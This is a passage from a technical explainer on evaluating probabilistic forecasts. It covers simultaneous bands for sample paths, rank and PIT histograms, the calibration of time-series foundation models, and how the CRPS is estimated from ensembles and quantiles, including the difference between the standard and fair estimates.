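By construction, about 90% of the paths stay inside the band throughout. If 24 hourly temperatures are independent and normal, c is 2.85, compared with 1.645 for separate 90% intervals. With a standard deviation of 2 °C, the band is ±5.7 °C instead of ±3.3 °C. When neighbouring hours are positively correlated, deviations tend to occur together on the same paths, so c is smaller. The method accounts for this automatically if the paths are sampled jointly, but drawing each step independently would make the band too wide.

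The multiplier c is also a sample quantile, so the software's default linear rule makes it slightly too small. With 100 paths, this rule takes position 90.1 among the sorted deviations, while rule 6 takes 90.9. The band also fits these paths slightly better than it would fit a new outcome, because the paths determine its centre and scale. Both effects shrink as m grows. For a skewed quantity such as rainfall, a symmetric band can extend below zero. The user can instead start from the 5% and 95% quantiles at each step and move both outwards until 90% of the paths stay inside.

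Without joint paths, a user can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% risk of a miss equally among the steps. With 24 steps, each interval must cover 99.6%, so for a normal distribution it extends 2.87 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the marginals are right, the band contains the whole path at least 90% of the time, whatever the dependence between steps, but it is wider than necessary when the steps are positively correlated.

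*The Simulacrum* (2026) also avoids paths, but does so by training a neural network to output the band directly. Training uses the pinball loss, a standard penalty for errors in a predicted quantile, and penalizes the worst step rather than the average across steps. Predicting the band directly avoids the errors that build up when sampling one step at a time, but the network has to learn the band for a horizon chosen in advance.

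A band built from sample paths reflects only the model's uncertainty, so Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend testing it on held-out data. Forecasters can also set the width from past forecast errors. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) did this for 96-step forecasts on six datasets. It took the largest scaled error from each past forecast and set the band using a corrected 90% quantile of those errors. With a constant scale, the bands contained the entire path 88.3% to 89.5% of the time, depending on the forecasting model. Taking the scale from a set of candidate forecasts raised this to 90.0% to 90.2%, but made the bands 17% to 21% wider.

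Even the narrower bands were about five times as wide as each series' standard deviation. A range that wide, centred on the mean, would contain more than 98% of the values of a normally distributed series. A user may therefore learn little beyond the series' usual range from a band that covers a whole 96-step path.

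## How is calibration checked when the forecast is a set of samples?

Counting how often past outcomes fell inside a 90% interval tests a forecast at only one confidence level. Forecasters can test all levels together by recording where each outcome fell within the distribution predicted for it.

### The probability integral transform and the rank histogram

For a parametric forecast, the outcome's position in the forecast distribution is the *probability integral transform* (PIT), the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome. If the forecast for 2 p.m. is normal with mean 18 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the temperature is 20 °C, the PIT is 0.84. When forecasts are calibrated, 10% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% quantile, 20% below its 20% quantile, and so on. The PIT values from many days are then uniform between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

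An ensemble has no formula for the CDF, so the forecaster counts members. The outcome's *rank* is one plus the number of members below it, and runs from 1 to m + 1. If the outcome is another draw from the distribution that produced the members, every rank is equally likely, by the same argument that gave the (k − j)/(m + 1) coverage formula. A *rank histogram* counts the ranks over many forecasts. The share of members below the outcome estimates the PIT and approaches it as m grows, so rank histograms and PIT histograms check the same property.

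*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) describes how to read the common shapes. This table shows how they arise when the true distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 2 °C.

| Fault in the forecast | Outcomes below its 10% quantile | Outcomes above its 90% quantile | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | Flat |
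| Standard deviation of 1.5 °C | 16.8% | 16.8% | U shape |
| Standard deviation of 2.6 °C | 4.8% | 4.8% | Hump |
| Mean 1 °C too low | 3.7% | 21.7% | Slope, rising to the right |

A U shape usually means the forecasts are too narrow, but a changing bias can also produce one. If the forecast mean is 1 °C too low on half the days and 1 °C too high on the other half, 12.7% of outcomes fall beyond each of the two quantiles, even though the standard deviation is correct.

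The meteorologist Thomas Hamill warned in 2001 that a flat histogram doesn't prove calibration, because different errors can cancel out. Suppose the forecast mean is 1 °C too low on a third of days and 1 °C too high on another third. On the remaining days the mean is right, but the standard deviation is 2.6 °C instead of 2 °C. Outcomes then fall below the 10% quantile on 10.1% of days and below the 25% quantile on 24.7%, so the histogram looks flat even though every forecast is wrong.

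Separate histograms for each season or type of weather can reveal such faults. Allen and colleagues also recommend monitoring calibration over time with *e-values*. After each forecast, the analyst multiplies a running product by (m + 1) × p, where p is the probability the analyst had assigned to the observed rank based on earlier ranks. If all ranks are equally likely, this factor averages 1. If the outcome has been above all 20 members 10% of the time, another such outcome multiplies the product by about 2.1. The analyst can reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the product reaches 20, while an ordinary test requires choosing the evaluation period in advance.

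### Small and large ensembles

When a perfect forecast has 20 members, the outcome falls outside their range 2/21, or 9.5%, of the time. The estimated PIT is then exactly 0 or 1, which practically never happens with a continuous CDF. An analyst who treats these estimates as ordinary PIT values will find too many at the ends and conclude that the forecast is overconfident. With m members, the variance of the estimates is (m + 2)/(12m), which for m = 20 is 10% more than the uniform distribution's 1/12.

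The expected share of outcomes outside the ensemble shrinks as m grows, so raw miss rates from ensembles of different sizes aren't comparable.

Binning the PIT values can make a calibrated forecast look biased. With 20 members, the estimated PIT has 21 possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. In a histogram with ten equal bins, the last bin contains three of these values and the others two, so the forecast appears too low. Plotting the 21 ranks separately avoids this. The analyst can also replace each rank by (rank − V)/(m + 1), where V is a random number between 0 and 1. For a calibrated forecast, the result is exactly uniform for any m.

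A large ensemble has too many ranks to plot separately. With 1,000 members and 500 forecasts, at least half of the 1,001 bars would be empty, so the analyst has to group the ranks. Each group should contain the same number of ranks, which is easiest if the total number of ranks has convenient divisors. For example, 999 members give 1,000 ranks, which can be split into 20 groups of 50. With 100 members there are 101 ranks, a prime number, but leaving out one member at random reduces this to 100, which can be divided evenly.

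### Ties and counts

Rainfall and sales are often exactly zero, so the outcome can tie with several members. If 12 of 20 members are dry and the day is dry too, the outcome could have any rank from 1 to 13. The usual solution is to choose one of these ranks at random. Always choosing the highest or the lowest would make a perfect forecast look biased.

Parametric forecasts of counts need the same treatment, because their CDF rises in jumps. If the forecast for daily sales is a Poisson distribution with mean 2, the CDF is 0.135 at zero sales and 0.406 at one. When the shop sells one item, the analyst draws the PIT at random between those two values. A non-randomized version instead spreads the observation evenly over that range in the histogram.

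Calibration measures that count how often the outcome is at or below each quantile can make a perfect forecast look miscalibrated when outcomes equal the quantiles. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of solar power at night. Output is always zero, so a perfect forecast has every quantile at zero, and every outcome counts as at or below each one. The 10% quantile therefore covers 100% of outcomes, an apparent error of 90 percentage points.

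### Is the histogram flat enough?

Even for a perfect forecast, the heights of the histogram's bars differ by chance. An analyst can draw a 95% range for each bar, but the result may depend on the number of bins. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) gives an example with 250 values, where the bars stay within these ranges with 20 bins but not with 50.

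Their alternative is to plot, without bins, the share of PIT values at or below each level z between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are calibrated, this share should be close to z. If N forecasts are also independent, the number of PIT values at or below z follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability z. With 250 forecasts, for example, the share at or below 0.5 should be between about 44% and 56% in 95% of cases.

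The more levels the analyst checks, the more likely even a perfect forecast is to leave such a range at one of them. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore widen the ranges until 95% of simulated uniform samples stay inside at all levels at once. Simultaneous bands around sample paths use the same idea. The method works for both exact PIT values and ranks, provided the forecast quantity is continuous.

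In simulations, the test detected deviations about as well as tests designed for particular faults. It was slightly worse at detecting the clustering of PIT values in the middle that too-wide forecasts produce. The bands also assume independent PIT values. Week-ahead forecasts issued every day overlap and share many errors, so 250 of them contain less information than 250 independent forecasts, and the bands would be too narrow.

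### Comparing spread with error

Weather forecasters also compare an ensemble's spread with the error of its mean. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, defines the *spread-error ratio* as

√((m + 1)/(m − 1)) × √(average ensemble variance / average squared error of the ensemble mean).

A ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is too narrow for its errors, and a ratio above 1 that it is too wide.

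The first factor corrects for ensemble size. Suppose the outcome and the members are independent draws from a distribution with variance s². The ensemble mean has variance s²/m, so its expected squared error is s²(1 + 1/m). The ensemble variance, calculated by dividing by m, averages s²(1 − 1/m). Without the correction, a perfect ensemble would therefore have a ratio of √((m − 1)/(m + 1)), which is 0.95 with 20 members and 0.82 with five. If the software divides by m − 1 instead, the correct factor is √((m + 1)/m). A parametric forecast with an exact mean and variance needs no correction.

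Roberts points out that a ratio of 1 is necessary for calibration but not sufficient, because forecasts that are too narrow can cancel out forecasts that are too wide. If the true variance is always 4 but the forecast variance is 1 on half the days and 7 on the rest, the ratio is still 1. A rank histogram would show the problem, since about 15% of outcomes would fall below the 10% quantile and another 15% above the 90% quantile.

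Members that share an error can also have a ratio of 1 while varying too much or too little from one forecast to the next. Roberts therefore also compares the members' total variance over all forecasts with that of the outcomes. Training a model against a sample-based score can cause this fault, which a later section covers.

### Checking the sampler against its own model

*Simulation-based calibration* uses ranks to check whether a sampling algorithm works. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues described it in 2018, building on earlier work by Cook, Gelman and Rubin. It applies to Bayesian models, which start from a *prior*, a distribution of plausible parameter values, and update it with data. Each round has four steps.

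1. Draw parameter values from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with those values.
3. Run the sampler on this dataset to get draws of the parameters.
4. Record the rank of each original value among the sampler's draws.

If the sampler is correct, its draws have the same distribution as the original value given the simulated data, so the rank of the original value among the draws should be uniformly distributed over many rounds.

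Säilynoja and colleagues applied this check to a well-known model of training courses in eight schools. They ran 500 rounds and examined the parameter that describes how much the courses' effects vary between schools. The original values had low ranks far too often, because the sampler rarely reached a narrow region where this parameter is small.

Many samplers produce each draw by modifying the previous one, so neighbouring draws are similar and the ranks aren't uniform even if the sampler is correct. Keeping only draws that are far enough apart in the sequence fixes this. In the schools example, the researchers kept 150 of every 3,000 draws.

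Simulation-based calibration does not use real outcomes, so a sampler for a random walk can pass even though a random walk is a poor model of hourly temperature because it ignores the daily cycle. The check can rule out a faulty sampler as the cause of bad forecasts, but only PIT values or ranks of real outcomes can show whether the forecasts are calibrated.

### Ranking whole paths

Flat histograms for every hour don't show whether the sample paths link the hours correctly. In the earlier example, temperatures in neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.9, but members drawn independently for each hour would still pass every hourly check. If the analyst instead ranked the observed 24-hour average among the members' averages, nearly two-thirds of outcomes would fall outside the central 90% of those averages.

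In the general method that Allen and colleagues describe, a *pre-rank function* reduces each path to one number, and the analyst ranks the outcome's number among the members' numbers. Almost any function is valid if it treats the outcome and the members alike.

The same check works when the forecast is a joint parametric distribution. The analyst evaluates the CDF of the reduced quantity, such as the average or maximum, at the value computed from the outcome. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) calls the result a projected PIT. For a joint normal forecast, the CDF of the average has a closed form, but the analyst would usually still need samples for the maximum.

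One early pre-rank function counts how many paths are at or below a given path at every step. It doesn't work for long paths, because most of them tie. If ten steps are independent, the chance that one path is below another at all of them is 1 in 1,024. Breaking the ties at random then produces a flat histogram whether or not the forecast is calibrated.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues proposed two alternatives in 2016. The *average rank* is the mean of a path's ranks at each step. It can miss forecasts that are much too narrow. With 20 members, for example, an outcome that is above all of them at half the steps and below all of them at the other half has an average rank of 11, the middle of the range from 1 to 21.

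*Band depth* measures how central a path is. It multiplies the number of paths below by the number above at each step, then averages the products. Ranks 3 and 19 among 21 both give 2 × 18 = 36, so an outcome that is too high can get the same band depth as one that is too low. A third option uses the energy score to measure how far a path is from the others.

Allen and colleagues compared these methods with simpler functions in a simulation. Each outcome was a path of ten normally distributed values, with a correlation of 0.37 between neighbouring values. Each ensemble had 20 members and one deliberate error in its mean, variance or correlation. Each histogram used 10,000 forecasts.

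| Number calculated for each path | What the histogram revealed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | Whether the mean was too high or too low | Errors in the variance |
| Band depth | Whether the variance was too high or too low | The direction of an error in the mean |
| Energy score | That the forecast had a fault | Which fault it was, since nearly all histograms had the same shape |
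| Mean of the path | Errors in the mean | Most of the effect of errors in variance and correlation |
| Variance within the path | Errors in the variance | Errors in the mean |
| Squared differences between neighbours, relative to the variance within the path | Errors in the correlation | Errors in the mean and variance |

The energy score can still be a good choice for a formal test of whether anything is wrong. To find out what to fix, Allen and colleagues recommend using several simple functions, each for a different feature, and correcting for the extra false alarms that come from running several tests.

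No fixed set of functions can detect every fault. In a second simulation, on a 30 × 30 grid, some ensembles had correlations that extended too far in one direction. None of the general functions detected this, and only one designed to compare directions did. A forecaster who cares about the peak value or the length of a dry spell should therefore rank that quantity itself.

### How well calibrated are time-series foundation models?

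In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong, all of which output quantiles. They used six datasets, including product reviews, blood glucose and US patents, and forecast 64 steps ahead. For each of nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, they compared its stated level with the share of outcomes at or below it, then averaged the nine gaps.

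On five of the datasets, the average gap was 1.2 to 7.7 percentage points for the foundation models and 6.1 to 20.4 points for two older methods, ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS. On the patent data, every model was overconfident, with gaps of 15 to 26 points. On the other datasets, the foundation models' intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide.

The comparison with ARIMA probably makes the foundation models look better than it should. On a synthetic series of pure normal noise, which ARIMA should forecast almost perfectly, ARIMA's intervals were twice the correct width. This suggests a problem with how the software calculated the intervals rather than a weakness of the method.

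Adler and colleagues also compared output forms by keeping the main body of each foundation model fixed and training different final layers on the same data. Quantiles, a Student t distribution and a mixture of several families were about equally well calibrated. A normal distribution was worse, and its intervals were consistently too wide. Heavy-tailed errors could explain this, as in the earlier example of a normal fitted to a Student t.

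To forecast 256 steps, some models have to feed their own output back in. Adler and colleagues compared drawing 100 sample paths with a method called branching, which continued the series from each of nine quantiles and merged the resulting 81 values per step back into nine. Sample paths were generally better calibrated, although both methods were overconfident, especially when the model produced short blocks. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast the whole period without feedback, tended to do even better and need much less computation.

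*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* covers more output forms, with 14 models and 55 dataset configurations. It uses the same nine quantiles, estimated from 100 sample paths when a model produces samples. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, first with all time steps pooled and then calculated separately for each step.

| Output form | Models | Gap, steps pooled | Gap, each step separately |
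|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of parametric families, sampled | Five older Moirai models | 4.8–5.4 | 7.8–8.6 |
| Quantiles | Chronos-Bolt (two sizes), Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 | 5.0–7.4 | 8.0–10.1 |
| Probabilities for bins | TabPFN-TS | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Tokens, sampled | Original Chronos (two sizes) | 10.2–10.4 | 12.4–12.5 |
| Whole paths from flow matching | Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 |

Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. The error from estimating quantiles with a finite number of samples can't explain this. With the default linear rule, a perfect forecast would appear to have a calibration gap of about 2.1 points with 20 samples and 0.4 with 100. On the 42 larger configurations, increasing the number of samples from 20 to 500 reduced Sundial's gap only from 14.9 to 14.2 points.

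The table doesn't show that sample paths are worse calibrated in general, because the models also differ in architecture and training data, and Sundial is the only one of its kind. The Moirai models in the first row also produce sample paths and were among the best calibrated.

Pooling the steps hid errors of the kind Hamill described. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the smallest Moirai model had a pooled gap of 0.8 points, but the average gap for separate steps was 9.8. Its errors at particular hours were as large as 38 points, in opposite directions at different times of day. Errors can also cancel between high and low forecasts. When the small version of the original Chronos predicted congestion on Seattle roads, 29% of the actual speeds were above its 90% quantile, although its pooled gap was 3.1 points.

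Both studies check each time step separately, so neither tests whether the paths have the right dependence between time steps. Perez-Diaz and colleagues pointed out this limitation in Adler and colleagues' work.

Users can correct some of the errors without retraining the model by relabelling its quantiles. If past outcomes fell below the "10%" quantile 18% of the time, the user treats it as the 18% quantile. On daily Seattle traffic, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Across all 14 models, relabelling based on the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the pooled gap in the later forecasts by 37%, but it reduced the gap for separate steps by only 19%.

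A single set of new labels moves every step in the same direction, so it can't correct a forecast whose errors have opposite signs at different hours. For the Moirai model on hourly Seattle traffic, relabelling increased the average gap for separate steps from 10.5 to 11.7 points on the later data.

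## How is the continuous ranked probability score computed from samples?

Calibration checks don't reward sharpness, so comparing forecasts requires a score that depends on both calibration and sharpness. The most common choice for a single quantity is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS of many parametric forecasts has an exact formula, but the CRPS of a sample set is an estimate, and its average depends on the number of samples and how the forecaster produced them.

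### Two ways to write the score

If F is the forecast CDF and y is the outcome, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where 1(x ≥ y) is 0 for values of x below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. At each threshold x, the squared error of the probability F(x) is the Brier score, a standard score for yes-or-no events. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds, and its unit is that of the forecast quantity, such as degrees.

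The same number can be calculated from distances. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where E stands for the expected value. To see why the two agree, write H for 1(x ≥ y). The distance between two values is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them, so E|X − y| is the integral of F(1 − H) + (1 − F)H. Similarly, ½E|X − X′| is the integral of F(1 − F). Subtracting the second from the first leaves F² − 2FH + H, which equals (F − H)² because H is always 0 or 1.

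The second term rewards spread. Without it, forecasters would do best to put all the probability on the median. For a point forecast the term is zero, so the CRPS equals the absolute error.

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form:

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where z = (y − μ)/σ, and Φ and φ are the standard normal CDF and density. With a mean of 18 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the CRPS is 0.47 °C if the temperature turns out to be 18 °C, 1.20 °C if it is 20 °C and 4.87 °C if it is 24 °C. If the forecast is calibrated, the average is σ/√π, or 1.13 °C. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, describe an R package with closed forms for many other families, including the gamma, Student t and Poisson distributions.

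### Two estimates from three samples

For m samples x₁, …, x_m, the *standard estimate* replaces both expected values with averages:

(1/m) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The double sum runs over all m² combinations of i and j, including each sample paired with itself. The *fair CRPS* divides the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead.

Suppose the samples are 1, 2 and 4 and the outcome is 3. The distances to the outcome are 2, 1 and 1, and their average is 1.333. The distances between samples are 1, 2 and 3, and each appears twice in the double sum, so the sum is 12. The standard estimate is 1.333 − 12/18 = 0.667, and the fair one is 1.333 − 12/12 = 0.333.

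The standard estimate is also the exact CRPS of a forecast that gives each sample a probability of 1/m. In this example, the CDF is 1/3 between 1 and 2, 2/3 between 2 and 4, and 1 from 4 upwards. The squared gaps are 1/9 from 1 to 2, 4/9 from 2 to 3, and 1/9 from 3 to 4, which again add up to 0.667.

With 10,000 samples there are about 50 million pairs, but sorting the samples avoids comparing them all. The i-th smallest sample is the larger value in i − 1 pairs and the smaller value in m − i pairs, so the sum of the distances over all pairs is

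S = Σ(2i − m − 1)x₍ᵢ₎,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest sample. For 1, 2 and 4, this gives −2 + 0 + 8 = 6. The spread term is S/m² in the standard estimate and S/(m(m − 1)) in the fair one. Sorting takes roughly m log m operations instead of m², or about 130,000 comparisons for 10,000 samples. Jordan and colleagues' package uses an equivalent sorted formula for the standard estimate, and *Context is Key* (2024), which presents a benchmark for forecasting with the help of text, uses one for the fair estimate.

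*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) reports that an estimate based on distances between samples varied more than one based on the samples' CDF. But Zamo and Naveau (2017) prove in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information* that the standard estimate has the same value whether it is computed from the CDF or from the distances between every pair of samples. The extra variation probably came from using only some of the pairs.

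Any CRPS estimate from samples is noisy for a single forecast. Zamo and Naveau repeatedly drew samples from a standard normal forecast and scored them against the same outcome. Half of the fair estimates were within about 7% of the exact CRPS with 100 samples, and within about 4% with 300. Averaging over many forecasts removes most of this noise, but not the bias in the standard estimate.

### Why the standard estimate is too high

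Let Δ be the expected distance between two independent draws from the forecast. In the standard estimate, m of the m² terms in the double sum compare a sample with itself and are always zero. The other m(m − 1) terms have an expected value of Δ each. The expected spread term is therefore ½Δ(1 − 1/m) instead of ½Δ, which makes the score too high by

Δ/(2m).

If the forecast is calibrated, the outcome behaves like another draw, so the expected distance from a sample to the outcome is Δ, the same as between two independent samples. The true expected CRPS is then Δ − ½Δ = ½Δ. With m samples, the standard estimate is too high by 1/m of this value, which is 5% for 20 samples and 1% for 100.

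This can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Model A forecasts this distribution exactly but supplies 10 samples, while model B forecasts temperatures 0.75 °C too warm but supplies 100 samples.

| | Expected CRPS of the underlying forecast | Average standard estimate | Average fair estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 10 samples | 1.13 °C | 1.24 °C | 1.13 °C |
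| Model B, 100 samples | 1.21 °C | 1.22 °C | 1.21 °C |

Ensembles that are too narrow also get better standard scores than ensembles with the correct spread. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calculated which spread gives the lowest expected score when the outcome and the members are normally distributed with the same mean. The first three rows of this table are Ferro's results, and the last two come from the same formula.

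| Members | Excess in a calibrated ensemble's standard score | Spread with the best standard score, relative to the correct spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.91 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.96 |

The bias doesn't always change the ranking. Ferro compared two seasonal rainfall forecasts from European weather centres. Their standard scores were 51 and 42 mm per month and their fair scores 49 and 39, so the same forecast had the better score both ways. Zamo and Naveau compared the estimates for wind forecasts from the 21-member Canadian ensemble at one location in France. For 2011, the standard estimate averaged about 0.75 m/s and the fair one about 0.70. With fewer members, the standard estimate rose, while the fair one hardly changed.

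### What the fair CRPS measures

*On the effect of ensemble size* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) examines how the number of members affects such scores and proposes the correction that leads to the fair CRPS. Dividing by m(m − 1) excludes each member's comparison with itself from the average, so the spread term has the correct expected value, ½Δ. The average fair CRPS therefore estimates the score the ensemble would get with infinitely many members.

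Adding D/(2M) to the fair CRPS, where D is the average distance between different members, gives an unbiased estimate of the standard score for an ensemble of any size M. A weather service can use this to estimate how much a larger ensemble would improve its score before running one.

Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value, over both the random members and the outcome, is best when the members are drawn from the outcome's distribution. A fair score therefore ensures only that a forecaster who has to submit random draws can't gain by drawing from the wrong distribution. A forecaster who could choose each member's value would do better to calculate the best values than to submit random draws, and no scoring rule can prevent this.

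The fair CRPS of a single forecast can look odd. With two members, it is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, whether they are 1 °C or 20 °C apart. The wide pair is penalized only when the outcome falls outside it, so the score is informative only as an average over many forecasts. This weakness also matters in training, which a later section covers.

With one member, the fair formula divides by zero. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) drops the spread term in that case, which leaves the absolute error. In the temperature example, a single random draw from the correct distribution would then score 2.26 °C on average, and always forecasting the median would score 1.60 °C. An ensemble from the same distribution would score 1.13 °C. Ferro shows that no useful fair score exists for one member, so a single simulation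 can't be compared fairly with an ensemble using such a score.

### Members that are not independent

The derivation assumes that members are independent when it sets the expected distance between two different members to Δ. Members that share an error are closer together on average than independent draws, so the fair CRPS subtracts too little for spread. If each member has the correct normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C, but any two members have a correlation of 0.2 because they share an error unrelated to the outcome, the average distance between members falls from 2.26 to 2.02 °C and the average fair CRPS rises from 1.13 to 1.25 °C.

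For a yes-or-no event, Ferro derived a fair version of the Brier score for ensemble members with a known, constant correlation c. It multiplies the usual correction by 1 + cm/(1 − c), which is 3.2 for m = 20 members and a correlation of only 0.1. Estimating c from the ensemble being scored would make the score unfair. Ferro also gives an example of dependent members for which no useful fair score exists.

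Ferro therefore suggests choosing the score according to how people will use the ensemble. If they treat the members as a random sample, the fair score is suitable. If they take the share of members above a threshold as the forecast probability, the analyst should use the standard estimate, which scores those shares without adjustment.

### Evenly spaced quantiles as members

Some forecasters supply evenly spaced quantiles of their distribution instead of random draws. With m values, the best levels for the standard score are (i − ½)/m for i from 1 to m, a result Zamo and Naveau credit to the meteorologist Jochen Bröcker. For ten values, these levels are 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%.

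The stepped CDF of these quantiles stays close to the true CDF, sometimes above it and sometimes below. It lacks the random gaps and clusters that raise the score of an ordinary sample, so the standard estimate needs almost no correction, but the fair formula still subtracts a correction. The average errors for a calibrated normal forecast are as follows.

| Ten values | Standard estimate | Fair estimate |
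|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 10% too high | Correct |
| Quantiles at 5%, 15%, …, 95% | 0.7% too high | 9.8% too low |

In Zamo and Naveau's simulations, the standard estimate with these quantiles was more accurate than any other combination of estimate and quantile levels for every distribution they tried. It gave better results with a few tens of quantiles than the other combinations did with several hundred.

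Zamo and Naveau also found that repeated quantile values distort the score. These occur because some statistical methods can produce only certain quantile levels, and when the user requests another level, the software returns the quantile for the nearest lower one. In one application to the Canadian wind forecasts, 1,002 requested quantiles contained only about 100 different values on average. Interpolating between the distinct values mostly fixes the distortion if there are at least about 30 levels. With fewer, they advise against scoring individual forecasts and recommend caution even with averages.

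Comparing the CRPS of quantiles with that of random members can mislead. In *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model*, Tian, Le Coz and colleagues (2024) compared their own 200-member ensembles with a 10-member ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They rejected the fair CRPS because their 200 members, 20 randomly perturbed copies of each of ten forecasts, weren't independent. Instead, they reduced the 200 members to ten quantiles and used the standard CRPS estimate for both ensembles.

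This made the number of values equal but not the bias, because the European members were closer to random draws. From the third week, Tian and colleagues' forecasts scored over 2% better than the European ensemble. The table suggests that replacing ten random members with ten quantiles could produce a gain of that size by itself. The advantage from using quantiles was probably less than the full 9%, though, because the 200 members came from only ten forecasts, which is still a small sample.

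### Which version do weather modellers use?

Google's weather model WeatherNext 3 produces 64 ensemble members using two separately trained networks. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) use the standard estimate in *WeatherNext 3* because members from the same network aren't independent draws. They add that the standard estimate better reflects the quality of the forecasts, because users receive 64 members rather than an infinite ensemble.

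With two networks, the fair CRPS could describe an infinite ensemble drawn from those same two networks or one drawn from an unlimited number of newly trained networks, and it isn't clear which it should describe. The second ensemble would include errors that the first can't include.

Rasp and colleagues make an exception for the European physical ensemble and score it with the fair CRPS, because they had only 48 of its 51 members. Some comparisons are therefore between a standard score and a fair one, which slightly favours the European ensemble because the standard score of a calibrated 64-member forecast is about 1.6% too high. WeatherNext 3 still scored much better, with up to 40% lower CRPS for temperature at weather stations in short-range forecasts.

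DeepMind's earlier model had a similar problem. *GenCast* (2023) explains that the model's ensemble members start from a limited set of estimates of the current atmosphere. A larger ensemble would have to reuse those estimates, and the fair CRPS doesn't account for this reuse.

Other developers prefer the fair version because it allows comparisons between ensembles of different sizes. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts with Flow Matching* (Delefosse, Charantonis and Béréziat, 2026) and *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* both give this reason. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) also uses the fair CRPS, although all the ensembles it compares have 56 members, so the choice has little effect on their ranking. Its printed formula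 omits the factor of ½ in the spread term, which is correct only if each pair of members is counted once. Counting both orders would subtract twice the correct amount, and a perfect forecast would score zero on average.

With about 50 members, the two versions differ by about 2% for a calibrated forecast. That difference is small compared with a 40% improvement, but significant compared with the roughly 5% by which WeatherNext 3 improved on its predecessor for many variables. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking which version each used.

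### Scoring a list of quantiles

The usual score for a single quantile is the *pinball loss*. If q is the forecast quantile at level α and y is the outcome, the loss is α(y − q) when y is at or above q, and (1 − α)(q − y) when y is below q. For a 90% quantile forecast of 136 units, demand of 146 gives a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while demand of 126 gives a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Because of this imbalance, forecasting the true 90% quantile gives the lowest average loss.

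The CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels from 0 to 1. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) scores quantile forecasts this way, replacing the integral over all levels with a sum over the available ones.

In the earlier shop forecast for day 1, the quantiles from 10% to 90% were 80, 86, 91, 95, 100, 106, 113, 122 and 136. If demand is 110, the nine pinball losses add up to 32.8, so twice their average is 7.29 units.

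Epidemic forecasting hubs usually write the same calculation in another form, the *weighted interval score*. It pairs the quantiles into intervals, such as 80 to 136 for the central 80%, and adds up penalties for the width of each interval, the distance by which the outcome misses it, and the distance from the outcome to the median. With the usual weights and the same nine quantiles, the result is again 7.29.

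A simple average over a few levels can differ noticeably from the CRPS. The table shows the average score of a calibrated normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C.

| Levels | Average score | Difference from the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| All levels (the CRPS) | 1.13 °C | – |
| Nine, from 10% to 90% | 1.23 °C | 9% higher |
| The 23 used by COVID-19 and influenza hubs | 1.01 °C | 11% lower |

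Pinball losses are smallest in the tails. The nine levels leave out the tails, while the hubs' list has extra levels there (1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99%). Weighting each level by the range of probabilities it represents would reduce the error. Comparisons between models are still valid if every model uses the same levels, because each pinball loss is a proper score for its quantile. But an average over nine levels shouldn't be compared with a CRPS calculated from samples.

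### Samples and quantiles in the same benchmark

GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for time-series models from Salesforce, and fev-bench both use the nine quantile levels from 10% to 90%. GIFT-Eval divides the total quantile loss by the sum of the absolute values of the outcomes and reports the result as the CRPS. fev-bench instead divides the loss by the typical error of a simple forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. Both benchmarks can score a model's quantiles directly, but samples first have to be converted to nine sample quantiles.

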